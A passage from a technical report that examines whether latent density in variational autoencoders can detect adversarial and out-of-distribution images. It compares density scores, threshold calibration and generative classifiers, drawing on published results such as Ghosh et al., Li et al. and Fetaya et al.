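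The test has two limitations. The search on the synthetic letters kept the letter and font fixed, so it couldn't have returned a picture of a different letter. Also, almost any pattern of noise would move an image in a direction nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional surface. For a ten-dimensional surface in a space of 784 pixels, only about 1.3% of a random change's squared length lies along the surface. The finding may therefore result more from the geometry of high-dimensional space than from anything specific to adversarial attacks.

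### Adversarial inputs on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues also looked for adversarial inputs that stay on the manifold, which are decoded attacks. For real datasets, they trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class, so that an altered 8 would remain an 8. A VAE-GAN is a VAE trained with an extra network that rewards realistic output. They let each coordinate of a code change by at most 0.3 and kept it between −2 and 2.

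Stutz and colleagues found such inputs on every dataset, though this was much harder than an ordinary attack on a classifier. In one picture a handwritten 8 lost its tail, and in another a pullover lost its collar. These changes look like normal variation, and the altered pictures could have come from the test set. Stutz and colleagues therefore argue that the classifier's mistakes on them are essentially ordinary generalisation errors.

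These attacks can't depend on reaching the distant tails of the prior, because the codes are limited in both how far they can move and what values they can take. With ten latent dimensions, a code can move at most 0.95 in a straight line, while two random samples from a standard normal prior are typically 4.5 apart. The permitted range includes about 63% of samples from that prior.

They could still reach a small density hole. In the earlier example with ten independent dimensions, a move of 0.95 from a cluster's centre would stay inside the sphere that contains 95% of the cluster's codes. The same move from a code nearer the edge could end outside it. A detector would also have to encode the finished picture, and the encoder might not return exactly the code the attacker used.

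A simpler example removes the uncertainty about density in input space. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to distinguish points on two concentric spheres (*Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) describes a version with radii 1 and 1.3). They searched for errors while keeping each point at its original distance from the centre, so every adversarial input they found was still on the correct sphere. If the data are spread evenly over each sphere, as in the standard version of this problem, the data are as dense around these errors as anywhere else on that sphere.

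Such errors can be close to almost every data point even if they are rare. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 0.1% of a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions. The errors are as far as possible from the other points when they form a single circular cap. Even then, half of the sphere lies within 0.14 of the cap, although two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart. In high dimensions most points lie close to any given equator, so even a cap this small reaches to within 0.14 of the equator parallel to its edge.

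This example has no VAE, so it doesn't measure latent density. But its adversarial inputs are points that the data source was as likely to produce as any others. There is therefore no general reason to expect an encoder to put them in sparse regions, unless the classifier's mistakes happened to coincide with the encoder's.

*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues in reply, on theoretical grounds, that if a model captures the relevant symmetries of the data, it can have adversarial inputs only in low-density regions. For the spheres, the symmetry is rotation. A classifier that uses only a point's distance from the centre gives every point on a sphere the same label, so if it labels one point correctly, it labels the whole sphere correctly. Any remaining errors must lie off the spheres, where there are no data.

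That argument applies to an idealised Bayesian neural network, and photographs don't have a symmetry as simple or complete as rotation. But it still shows that errors in dense regions are a fault of the classifier and not an unavoidable feature of the data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) supports this with a method that classifies the spheres almost perfectly, even under attack. The hypothesis about low-density regions may therefore hold for adversarial inputs to a nearly ideal classifier but fail for the classifiers people use.

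### Codes inside image generators

Image generators provide evidence from larger models. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, studied classifiers that distinguish real photographs from generated ones. They used Stable Diffusion, which gradually turns random noise into a picture that matches a written prompt. They could make the classifiers mistake generated pictures for real photographs by adjusting only the starting noise.

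In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues used the prompt "a photo of a cat" with 200 random starting codes and found a successful adversarial code for 164 of them. In a three-dimensional t-SNE plot, the adversarial codes were intermingled with the starting ones. They conclude that a small change to an ordinary code is enough to make it adversarial and that adversarial codes don't occupy a distinct region.

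This counts against the idea that all adversarial inputs gather in one unusual part of a latent space, but the codes differ from those in the hypothesis. They are a diffusion model's starting noise, drawn from a standard normal distribution. No encoder produced them from training images, so there is no aggregated posterior in which to look for holes.

The plot also can't rule out a fall in density. Each code has 16,384 coordinates, so random codes lie about 128 units from the origin and about 181 units from one another. If an attack moved a code 10 units straight outwards, the code would be about 14 standard deviations beyond the usual distance from the origin. Its nearest neighbour would still be the original code, so a t-SNE plot would tend to place the two side by side, and the adversarial codes would look mixed with the ordinary ones.

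*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) uses the VAE inside Stable Diffusion, which is closer to the setting of the hypothesis. Each attack starts from the code of a clean image, and a penalty discourages differences of more than 16 on the 0-to-255 colour scale between the decoded picture and that image. The resulting changes are smooth rather than grainy, and they fooled many classifiers that weren't used to create them. An attack can therefore work without the kind of pixel noise that made Song's images improbable.

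The search for these codes can end in a dense or a sparse region of latent space, because its penalty applies to pixels and doesn't constrain latent density. Two very similar pictures may also have codes that are far apart, because a decoder can respond weakly to some changes in the code.

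## How can latent density be measured and turned into a flag?

Flagging an input requires a score and a threshold above which the input counts as suspect. The simplest scores compare an input's code with a single centre, so they do not flag a code in a density hole. Detecting such a hole requires a record of where the training codes lie, and that record becomes less informative as the latent space gains dimensions. All these scores need only the encoder at test time, but the hole indicator also needs repeated passes through the decoder.

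In the formulas, z is an input's code, m is the number of latent dimensions and N is the number of training images. A higher score means an emptier region.

### Scores with a single centre

With a standard normal prior, the negative log density is

−log p(z) = ½‖z‖² + (m/2) log 2π

where ‖z‖ is the code's distance from the origin. It takes m multiplications and no training data. In the one-dimensional example with clusters at −0.95 and +0.95, the score is 0.92 in the hole at z = 0 and 1.37 at a cluster centre, so the hole looks safer than the centre. In many dimensions, the distance from the prior's typical set, |‖z‖ − √(m − 1)|, flags codes near the origin but still misses holes on the shell.

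The KL divergence of q(z|x) from the prior takes almost as little compute, since it uses only the encoder's means and standard deviations. It is also centred on the prior, so it misses the same inputs. It rises when q(z|x) becomes narrower, so a high value may reflect the distribution's width rather than its position.

Mahalanobis distance replaces the prior's centre and shape with those of the training codes. If the training codes have mean μ̂ and covariance matrix Σ̂, the squared distance is

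d²(z) = (z − μ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (z − μ̂)

The Mahalanobis distance measures distance in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between dimensions. Suppose two latent dimensions have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The codes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the origin, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1.05 and 20, because the positive correlation makes coordinates with opposite signs less likely. Computing the distance takes about m² multiplications for m latent dimensions. However, a single mean and covariance can't represent a gap between clusters, so the hole in the one-dimensional example still gets the lowest possible score.

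Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, use this distance to choose between two controllers for a simulated particle accelerator. A fast controller trained by reinforcement learning runs while the beam resembles the training data, and a slower adaptive controller takes over when it doesn't. Their VAE has three latent dimensions. They measure distance from the standard normal prior, so a larger distance always means lower prior density.

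When Saxena and Scheinker moved a magnet by up to a metre, the beam's code drifted away from the training codes. The plotted distances are roughly 2 to 4 for ordinary beams and 5 to 6 for the largest movements. If these distances are squared, as in their formula, 17% of samples from the reference distribution would score above 5 and 11% above 6, so a threshold in that range could cause frequent false alarms. They treat the threshold as something to calibrate and don't report detection rates.

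### Scores built from the training codes

The most direct score is the negative log of the aggregated posterior:

−log q(z) = −log [ (1/N) Σ q(z|xᵢ) ]

This method requires storing the mean and standard deviation of every training image's cloud, which comes to 1.2 million numbers for 60,000 images and ten dimensions. Scoring one code takes 600,000 squared differences, about as much arithmetic as one pass through a small decoder. At this scale, the computation that Glazunov and Zarras wanted to avoid is modest.

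For larger datasets, a Monte Carlo estimate averages over a random subset of S training images instead of all N. This takes only a fraction S/N of the computation, but the estimate can be badly wrong when the clouds are narrow. The density at a code then comes almost entirely from a few nearby clouds, and a random 600 of 60,000 images has only a 1% chance of including any particular one, so most ordinary codes would look isolated. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato avoided this by using the 100 nearest training codes.

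A kernel density estimate places an identical bump of width h on each training code zᵢ and averages the bumps:

q̂(z) = (1/N) Σ Normal(z; zᵢ, h²I)

The formula closely resembles the aggregated posterior, which uses each image's own cloud as the bump. It takes a similar amount of computation, but the designer has to choose h. A small h makes new inliers look isolated, while a large one fills in the holes. In the one-dimensional example, once h exceeds about 0.9, the two peaks merge and the middle of the hole becomes the densest point.

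Nearest-neighbour scoring uses the distance r from z to its k-th nearest training code. A ball of that radius contains k of the N codes, so the density is approximately

q̂(z) ≈ k / (N × volume of a ball of radius r in m dimensions)

Ranking codes by r is therefore the same as ranking them by this density estimate. A simple search compares z with all N codes, which *ReMaD* (2026) notes can take a lot of computation for large datasets.

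*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a version that first scales every code to length 1. This discards the distance from the origin, so a code in the tails gets the same score as an ordinary code in the same direction. In one dimension, z = 3 and z = 0.95 both become 1.

A Gaussian mixture summarises the training codes with K normal distributions:

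q̂(z) = Σ wₖ Normal(z; μₖ, Σₖ)

The weights wₖ add up to 1. Once fitted, the mixture needs about K × m² multiplications per code, regardless of the number of training images. A mixture with too few components can spread density across a gap between training codes, while one with too many can put narrow peaks around individual codes. With two components, the mixture can match the example's aggregated posterior exactly.

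A second generative model fitted to the codes can represent more complicated distributions. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes estimating the density with a latent diffusion model. But this density is also a learned likelihood, so it may fail on unfamiliar codes much as likelihood fails on unfamiliar images.

### Does fitting the training codes improve detection?

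*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series across Heterogeneous Domains* compares scoring by the prior with scoring by a fitted aggregated posterior. The data are 237 measurements of computing jobs, and the anomalies include stalled inputs and crashed processes. With a fixed normal prior, the fitted score gave clearly better results in both architectures tested. With a learned Gaussian-mixture prior, each score performed better in one architecture, as one would expect if the prior had already adapted to the codes.

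The paper attributes the improvement to holes in the aggregated posterior. For the models with a fixed prior, however, the fitted distribution was a single Gaussian, which can't detect gaps between clusters. The improvement for these models must have come from correcting the centre, spread or correlations of the reference distribution, as in the example of (1, 1) and (1, −1). Codes like (1, −1) can lie in density holes, but these holes are beside the training codes, not between clusters of them.

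The models in this comparison also have a second encoder that absorbs differences between operating conditions, so the results may not apply to an ordinary VAE. Latent scoring was fast, taking about 9 milliseconds for a batch of 32, compared with 19 for an ordinary VAE that also had to reconstruct its input.

### Separating holes from tails

The ratio of the aggregated posterior to the prior is low in both density holes and tails, but the code's position under the prior tells them apart:

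- **Density hole:** the ratio is low and the code is where samples from the prior usually fall.
- **Tail:** the ratio is low and the code is farther out than nearly all samples from the prior.

In the one-dimensional example, 99% of the prior's probability lies between −2.58 and 2.58. The low ratio at z = 0 indicates a hole because it falls inside this range, while the low ratio at z = 3 indicates a tail because it falls outside. In many dimensions, the range would be the shell that contains most samples from the prior.

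Computing the ratio requires one extra evaluation of the prior. Any error in the estimate of the aggregated posterior carries over to the ratio, and judging how unusual a low-ratio input is among inliers still requires a threshold.

The table compares the scores on the same three codes.

| Score | Hole, z = 0 | Cluster centre, z = 0.95 | Tail, z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log prior density | 0.92 | 1.37 | 5.42 |
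| KL term, for a cloud of width 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 5.25 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 0.91 | 9.07 |
| −log aggregated posterior | 4.73 | 0.41 | 23.8 |
| −log kernel density, h = 0.2 | 3.37 | 0.59 | 16.8 |
| Distance to the 10th nearest of 1,000 codes | 0.25 | 0.008 | 1.43 |
| −log ratio | 3.81 | −0.96 | 18.3 |

*The kernel density values assume a very large number of training codes. The nearest-neighbour distances are approximate and use codes sampled from the training clouds.*

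All seven scores flag the tail most strongly. The first three wrongly rank the hole as safer than the cluster centre, while the other four rank it as less safe.

### Why more dimensions make density harder to estimate

Estimating density at a point requires training codes close to it, and there may be none in a high-dimensional latent space. Suppose 60,000 training codes follow a standard normal distribution, and we measure their distances from a typical new code.

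| Latent dimensions | Distance to the nearest training code | Distance to a random training code |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| 70 | 8.3 | 11.8 |

In 70 dimensions, the nearest training code is 70% as far away as a random one. A kernel wide enough to reach it would also smooth over most holes. More data helps very little, because halving the nearest-neighbour distance in m dimensions takes roughly 2ᵐ times as many codes. Real training codes often vary mainly along a few directions, which makes the problem less severe.

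*VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates* (Ascarate, 2026) describes the same problem in terms of angles. In a high-dimensional latent space, codes spread over a sphere so that almost any two are nearly at right angles. The distance between them is then about √2 times the sphere's radius, whether the codes are ordinary or unfamiliar. To address this, Ascarate trains the VAE with an extra term that pulls the codes towards one direction and compresses them into a small part of the sphere.

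A follow-up by Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), *High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure*, reports results for this method. The score is an input's average distance to its k nearest training codes, with encoder means as the codes. The anomalies are unusual planetary scenes in the Mars Rover images and galaxies that people labelled as odd in Galaxy Zoo.

| Images | Ordinary VAE | Compressed VAE |
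|---|---|---|
| Mars Rover | 66 | 76 |
| Galaxy Zoo | 74 | 79 |

*Approximate ROC AUC, in percent.*

Unlike the hole indicator's results, these are direct evidence of where unfamiliar images land. In both ordinary VAEs, anomalies tend to have codes farther from the training codes than new ordinary images do. But the tendency is too weak to pass the test proposed earlier, in which more than half of the problematic inputs must fall below the density that 95% of inliers exceed. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, passing would require a ROC AUC of about 88%. An AUC of 66% would put only about 14% of anomalies below that density, and 79% would put about 31% there.

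Compression also helped on CIFAR-10. Ascárate and colleagues report that, at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers, the false-alarm rate was about ten percentage points lower than with other methods when the outliers came from datasets very different from CIFAR-10, and about thirty points lower when they came from CIFAR-100. This gives some support to the idea that limiting the latent space makes outliers easier to detect. But the extra training term changes both the codes and the reconstructions, so the gain doesn't show that outliers were already in holes before compression.

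### One code or many?

An encoder maps each input to a distribution over latent codes, so the designer must decide which code to score. Scoring the mean takes little computation and gives the same result every time. Averaging the score over samples from the distribution takes more computation but also accounts for the distribution's width.

The choice can reverse the ranking of two inputs. The next table uses −log q(z) in the one-dimensional example.

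| Mean of the cloud | Standard deviation | Score at the mean | Average score over samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.3 (an ordinary training image) | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.41 | 4.01 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 4.73 | 3.29 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.73 | 2.52 |

The second input has an ordinary mean, but most of its wide cloud lies outside the cluster. The fourth has its mean in the middle of the hole, but many of its samples land in the two clusters. Scoring the mean ranks the fourth input as more suspicious than the second, and averaging over samples reverses that order. Scoring a single sample, as the study of computing jobs did, gives the value in the last column on average but adds random variation.

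Averaging over sampled codes isn't always better than using the encoder's mean. If the encoder leaves 60 of 70 dimensions unused, it returns a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1 in each of them for every image. The means therefore contain almost no noise in those dimensions, but sampled codes contain 60 dimensions of it, which can hide differences in the other ten.

The reference codes should be the same kind as the code being tested, either means or samples. Suppose that in each of ten dimensions the inliers' means have a variance of 0.5, and sampling from each input's cloud adds another 0.5. The means will then typically lie about 2.2 from the origin, and the samples about 3.2. Comparing a test image's mean with sampled training codes would therefore make ordinary images look unusually close to the centre.

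### Choosing a threshold

A density score has no natural cut-off, because its scale depends on the number of dimensions, the coordinates and the estimator. A false-alarm rate is easier to interpret. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the VAE, encode the training images and fit the density estimate to their codes.
2. Score a separate set of inliers that neither the VAE nor the density estimate has used.
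3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 1%, and set the threshold so that 1% of these inliers score above it.
4. Fix every setting, then measure detection on several kinds of problematic input that played no part in choosing the score, the number of neighbours, the kernel width or the threshold.

Step 1 should use only training codes. Glazunov and Zarras show nines landing between zeros and ones, but their density plot includes the encoder means of the nines, so the hole between the zeros and ones appears as the densest region. This is a reasonable way to show where the outliers landed, but a detector fitted to the same codes would treat the nines as the most ordinary images.

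Skipping step 2 makes the false-alarm rate look lower than it is. The nearest-neighbour procedure in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* sets the threshold from distances within the reference dataset. If those images also trained the encoder, new inliers may lie farther from the reference codes than those codes lie from each other, and more than the intended share will exceed the threshold. The search must also exclude each training code from its own neighbours, or its nearest-neighbour distance will always be 0.

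The number of held-out inliers limits how precisely the designer can set the false-alarm rate. With 1,000 inliers, the threshold for a 1% rate is the tenth-highest score, and the true rate has a 95% chance of being between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With 10,000 inliers, the range narrows to between about 0.8% and 1.2%. These ranges assume that future inliers come from the same source as the held-out ones. A generative classifier may need a separate threshold for each class. Even with a low false-alarm rate, most flags can still be false alarms when problematic inputs are rare.

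Step 4 needs several kinds of problematic input because a score that detects one kind can miss another. A designer who tries ten kernel widths and keeps the one that best separates house numbers from photographs has tuned the detector to house numbers. The study of computing jobs reports peak F1, which combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct, at the best possible threshold for each run. Finding that threshold requires knowing which test records are anomalies. Peak F1 is suitable for comparing scores, but an operator who has to set the threshold in advance should expect a lower F1.

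### Adding reconstruction error

Latent density can't distinguish two inputs that the encoder maps to the same cloud. Images A and B in the earlier example therefore get identical latent scores, but B's log-likelihood at the shared code is −120.4 nats, compared with −10.5 for A, because half of B's reconstruction is wrong. A threshold on reconstruction error would easily flag B.

Reconstruction error, in turn, misses inputs that have codes in a low-density region but that the decoder still reconstructs well. Using both scores misses only the case described earlier, where an input has an ordinary code and a good reconstruction.

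Low latent density and high reconstruction error often flag the same inputs. *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (2022) reports earlier findings that codes in areas where the prior and aggregated posterior disagree can decode to obscure and corrupted images. An input encoded in such an area may therefore fail both tests, so reconstruction error adds the most information when the code lies among the training codes.

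Adding the raw reconstruction error and latent score usually works poorly because reconstruction error can vary by hundreds of nats, which can hide a latent difference of five. A simple alternative is to set a separate threshold for each score and flag any input that exceeds either one. If each threshold has a 0.5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate is at most 1%, even if the scores are correlated.

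In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty*, Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2023) tested an early combination of this kind in normalizing flows, which are invertible models. In theory, such a model reconstructs every input perfectly, but in practice rounding errors accumulate, especially where the function is steep. Osada and colleagues argue that this happens more for unfamiliar inputs.

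Their latent score is the distance from the typical set, |‖z‖ − √m|. To combine it with reconstruction error, they shift each code along the line through the origin before decoding it. The shift grows with the square of the latent score, so it adds reconstruction error mainly to codes far from the typical set.

| Inliers | Problematic inputs | Latent distance | Reconstruction error | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
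| CIFAR-10 | Average of 11 kinds | 79.5 | 94.9 | 96.3 |
| TinyImageNet | Average of 10 kinds | 88.7 | 79.9 | 97.4 |
| TinyImageNet | Photographs of faces | 97.5 | 46.7 | 95.6 |
| TinyImageNet | Weaker Carlini–Wagner attack | 51.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 |

*ROC AUC, in percent. TinyImageNet contains photographs of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes.*

In the last two rows, latent distance detects only the faces and reconstruction error detects only the attack, which is why combining them helps. To find out why distance failed on Carlini–Wagner attacks against CIFAR-10, Osada and colleagues split each latent code into two parts. The attacks changed the lengths of both parts, but the changes cancelled out in the total, so the abnormal codes were still a normal distance from the origin.

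These results may not carry over to VAEs. Osada and colleagues did not use one, partly because VAE reconstructions are often blurry even for inliers, which makes them harder to distinguish from problematic inputs. They also excluded adversarial inputs that stay on the data manifold, which could have both ordinary latent codes and small reconstruction errors.

*Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (Yousefi and Debroy, 2026) combines the two signals in a modified VAE. In collaborative inference, a small device runs the first layers of a classifier and sends the features to a server, which runs the rest. An attacker who intercepts the features can replace them with ones that cause a wrong classification. The detector uses both the features' reconstruction error and their latent shift, which is the distance between their latent code and where the codes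 of legitimate features should be. Because latent shift measures distance rather than density, it may have the same blind spot as the single-centre scores.

On features from CIFAR-100 images, a simple detector using both signals caught 94.5% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.4% of legitimate features. When the connection was noisy, it caught 95.8% of attacks but wrongly flagged 30.1% of legitimate features, because harmless noise moved the codes and worsened the reconstructions in much the same way as an attack.

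Yousefi and Debroy therefore also measured the median of the reconstruction error across the features and its typical deviation from that median. Bursts of noise affect a few features severely and most not at all, so these measures stay fairly stable. The next table gives results for the VGG19 classifier under a strong attack on the features from its 20th layer.

| Noise | Without the added measures | With the added measures |
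|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 44.3 | 81.5 |
| Severe | 31.4 | 55.5 |
| Extreme | 43.4 | 46.5 |

*ROC AUC, in percent.*

Detection was much better at some earlier layers. At the 16th layer, under severe noise, the added measures raised the ROC AUC from 75% to 100%. But Yousefi and Debroy don't test latent shift and reconstruction error separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

The detector may also be responding to changes made by the attacker's VAE rather than to an unusual latent position. The attacker creates false features by mixing the code of the real features with a target code and decoding the result with a separate VAE. In an attack on the third layer of another classifier, AlexNet, passing the features through that VAE caused errors on 83% of them even when the real code was left unchanged. Decoding alone evidently altered the features a great deal, and a detector could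 pick up those changes regardless of where the code lay.

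## How do generative classifiers use latent density to reject inputs?

An ordinary image classifier gives every image one of its labels, because its last step turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Glazunov describes this step as dividing the feature space into cones, one per class, so every input falls into one. A generative classifier can also reject an input. Some do so when the image's latent code lies far from the codes of its class, while others use likelihood and don't check latent density.

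### Classifying by Bayes' rule

A generative classifier models p(x|y), the probability density of a picture x among pictures of class y. Bayes' rule turns these densities into a probability for each label:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x), where p(x) is the sum of p(x|c) p(c) over all classes c

Suppose a model covers shirts, shoes and bags, all equally common, and receives two pictures.

| Picture | log p(x\|shirt) | log p(x\|shoe) | log p(x\|bag) | Probability of "shirt" | log p(x) |
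|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −250 | −262 | −270 | 99.999% | −251 |
| B | −900 | −912 | −920 | 99.999% | −901 |

The label probabilities are the same because they depend only on the differences between classes. But picture B is 650 nats less likely overall because it has a low likelihood under every class. A threshold on p(x) lets the classifier reject B instead of assigning it a label. This only works if unfamiliar pictures get low likelihoods, and the earlier results on MNIST and SVHN show that they often don't.

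In a VAE, p(x|y) is itself an average over codes:

p(x|y) = ∫ p(x|z, y) p(z|y) dz

An image can be unlikely under a class because its latent code is unusual for that class or because the decoder reconstructs it badly. A designer can set one threshold on the combined score or check the code and the reconstruction separately.

### One latent cluster per class

Ghosh, Losalka and Black (2018), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks Using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, check them separately. Their prior is a mixture of normal distributions with one component per class. For MNIST, the latent space has ten dimensions. Each digit's centre has a 1 in a different coordinate and 0 in the rest, so any two centres are √2 (about 1.41) apart.

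The encoder f outputs only a mean. Training adds random noise ε of a fixed size to this mean, decodes the result with the decoder g, and minimises

‖x − g(f(x) + ε)‖² + α‖f(x) − μ_y‖²

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second pulls the code towards μ_y, the centre for the picture's true class, and α sets the balance between the two terms. To classify a new picture, the model encodes it and chooses the class with the nearest centre.

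The model then rejects the picture if it fails either of two tests:

1. **Latent test:** the Mahalanobis distance from the code to the chosen centre exceeds a limit equivalent to three standard deviations in one dimension.
2. **Output test:** the reconstruction error exceeds a limit set in the same way.

The latent test uses latent density directly. Unlike the single-centre scores described earlier, it can reject a code that falls between clusters. The clusters are also tiny. Ghosh and colleagues use a noise variance of 1/3000 for MNIST, a standard deviation of about 0.018. If the codes of each class have the same standard deviation, the latent test accepts only codes within about 0.095 of a centre. The ten accepted balls together fill less than two billionths of the volume of a cube with sides of length 1, so almost all of the latent space is empty by design.

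Prior density is also low in these gaps because the designer has moved the prior to where the training codes are, so the gaps aren't density holes as defined earlier.

### Which threshold stops an attack?

Suppose an attacker wants a handwritten 2 to pass for a 5. The altered image must still look like a 2, but its code must lie near the centre of the cluster for 5. The decoder should turn a code from that cluster into a 5, so the reconstruction error will be large. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the attacker could avoid this error only by finding a point near the centre that decodes to a 2. In this report's terms, that point would be a continuity hole in a dense region.

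A competent attacker's picture has an ordinary code for the wrong class, so rejecting it depends mostly on the output test. Such a picture is a counterexample to the idea that adversarial inputs have codes in low-density regions.

Ghosh's team first measured what the two tests cost on unaltered pictures. COIL-100 is a collection of photographs of 100 objects.

| Dataset | Correct without thresholds | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Rejected |
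|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.67 | 97.97 | 0.22 | 1.81 |
| SVHN | 95.06 | 92.80 | 4.58 | 2.62 |
| COIL-100 | 99.89 | 98.40 | 0 | 1.60 |

*Percentage of test images.*

On SVHN, the model mislabels 4.94% of house numbers without the thresholds, and with them it still accepts and mislabels 4.58%. About 93% of the mislabelled pictures therefore have codes close to the wrong centre and acceptable reconstructions. The model had labelled most of the rejected pictures correctly.

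The tests do much better against attacks. Ghosh and colleagues attacked the MNIST encoder with FGSM at increasing strengths. The share of pictures the model accepted but mislabeled peaked at 3.89%, then fell because the model rejected more pictures as the attacks grew stronger. On SVHN and COIL-100, the model rejected every picture altered by FGSM and by two stronger methods that take many small steps.

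None of those attacks took the decoder into account, so Ghosh's team designed one that did. It jointly minimises the size of the change, the reconstruction error and the distance to the target centre, with steep penalties for exceeding either threshold. They ran it on 100 images from each of the ten classes in MNIST and SVHN, with each of the other nine classes as the target. In all 9,000 attempts per dataset, the model either rejected the result or labelled it correctly.

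They also tested fooling images, which are unrecognisable but which an ordinary classifier labels confidently. Starting from random noise, they searched for images that would pass both tests. Most results fooled the encoder but failed the output test. The few that passed both had turned into legitimate pictures of the target class.

When Ghosh and colleagues let the encoder vary the amount of noise instead of fixing it, reconstructions became blurry even for ordinary digits. They had to raise the limit on reconstruction error, and the model rejected far fewer attacks. They don't report how many rejections came from each test, so their results don't show how much latent density contributed.

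The model can still label a picture it has rejected. It searches for the code whose decoded image is closest to the picture, starting once from each class centre, and assigns the class nearest to the best code it finds. This recovered the right label for 97% of FGSM attacks at a strength of 0.06 and 87% at 0.30. It also correctly labelled 110 of the 181 ordinary MNIST digits that the thresholds had rejected.

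### Rejecting by likelihood and confidence

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built a generative classifier that has no latent test. Their "deep Bayes" model estimates log p(x, y) for each class by drawing ten codes from an encoder that also receives the label. It averages the importance weights p(x, z, y) / q(z|x, y), takes the logarithm and applies Bayes' rule. Three tests can then reject the picture:

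- The marginal test rejects a picture if log p(x) is too low.
- The logit test rejects it if log p(x, y) is too low for the predicted class y.
- The divergence test rejects it if its class probabilities differ too much from the average for training pictures with that label.

The first two tests use likelihood, and the third uses the classifier's confidence. The likelihood includes a density for the codes, but the average combines it with the reconstruction, so a good reconstruction can compensate for a low-density code. The model never compares a code with the training codes.

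Li and colleagues tried several ways of connecting image, latent code and label. The most robust design had a bottleneck, in which the image and the label each depend only on the code. Under a strong attack on MNIST that changed pixels by up to 0.3, this design kept 29.7% accuracy, while the other three generative designs kept 2.3% to 7.4%. In a test of telling aeroplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10 photographs, with changes of up to 0.05, it kept 83.9% accuracy and the others kept about 67% to 68%.

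Each detection threshold was set to flag 5% of the training pictures. The likelihood tests detected FGSM attacks on MNIST at strengths of 0.3 and above, where the damage is obvious to a person. On the photographs, they missed attacks of strength 0.1 that were visible and often successful. The divergence test detected more than 95% of Carlini–Wagner attacks on MNIST, because this attack stops as soon as the wrong label scores slightly higher than the right one. Some of the resulting digits are also ambiguous to people.

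Low accuracy was the bigger obstacle. On all ten CIFAR-10 classes, two of the fully generative designs labelled fewer than half of the ordinary test images correctly, so Li's team used only two classes. When they modelled features from an existing classifier instead of pixels, accuracy rose to about 90% and the logit test detected attacks much better.

Around the same time, Schott and colleagues developed a related method called analysis by synthesis in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*. It scores each class by how well the model can reproduce the picture as a member of that class. According to Li and colleagues, the score is a reweighted ELBO, and computing it for one picture and one class takes thousands of random codes and dozens of optimisation steps. The ELBO compares codes with a prior, so this method doesn't measure the density of the aggregated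 posterior either.

### Why the class barely affects the likelihood

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, tested whether likelihood can protect a generative classifier and found that it did on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. They used a version of Glow, the flow model described earlier, with one normal distribution per class in its latent space.

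The main difficulty is that the label has little effect on the likelihood. Knowing which of ten classes an image belongs to can lower its negative log-likelihood by at most log 10, or 2.3 nats, on average. The total for a CIFAR-10 image is several thousand nats, almost all of it from details such as background, lighting and pose. A model can therefore do very well on its training objective while nearly ignoring the class. Trained on likelihood alone, Fetaya's model classified 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Adding a classification loss raised this to 83.2% but made the likelihood slightly worse.

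A generative classifier can give the right label a probability of 99.999% when that label's log-likelihood is only about 14 nats higher than the others'. Log-likelihoods vary far more than that from one ordinary photograph to the next. A photograph of a cat paired with the label "dog" therefore has a normal-looking likelihood, and a test like Li's logit test won't detect the mismatch.

Fetaya and colleagues then attacked the model with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which follows the classifier's gradients, and the boundary attack. The boundary attack works without gradients. It starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original while keeping it misclassified.

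| Dataset | Attack | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker also targets the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 17 |
| MNIST | Boundary | 43 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | 67 | 100 |

*Percentage of attacks that fooled the classifier and escaped detection, for the model with the extra classification loss.*

On CIFAR-10, the boundary attack succeeded every time, even though Fetaya and colleagues had set a threshold strict enough to reject 21.4% of ordinary test photographs. On MNIST, the second attacker has to stay undetected along the whole route from one digit to another, while the first can pass through pictures that the detector would reject. That would explain why the success rate fell from 43% to 0% even though the second attacker is better informed.

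To see why the datasets differ, they blended pairs of images from different classes in varying proportions. Only 0.5% of the 1,487 MNIST pairs had every blend pass the detector, compared with all 1,179 CIFAR-10 pairs. The CIFAR-10 blends also had slightly higher likelihoods, on average, than real photographs. Averaging two unrelated photographs lowers the contrast, so this fits the earlier explanation that simple images get higher likelihoods.

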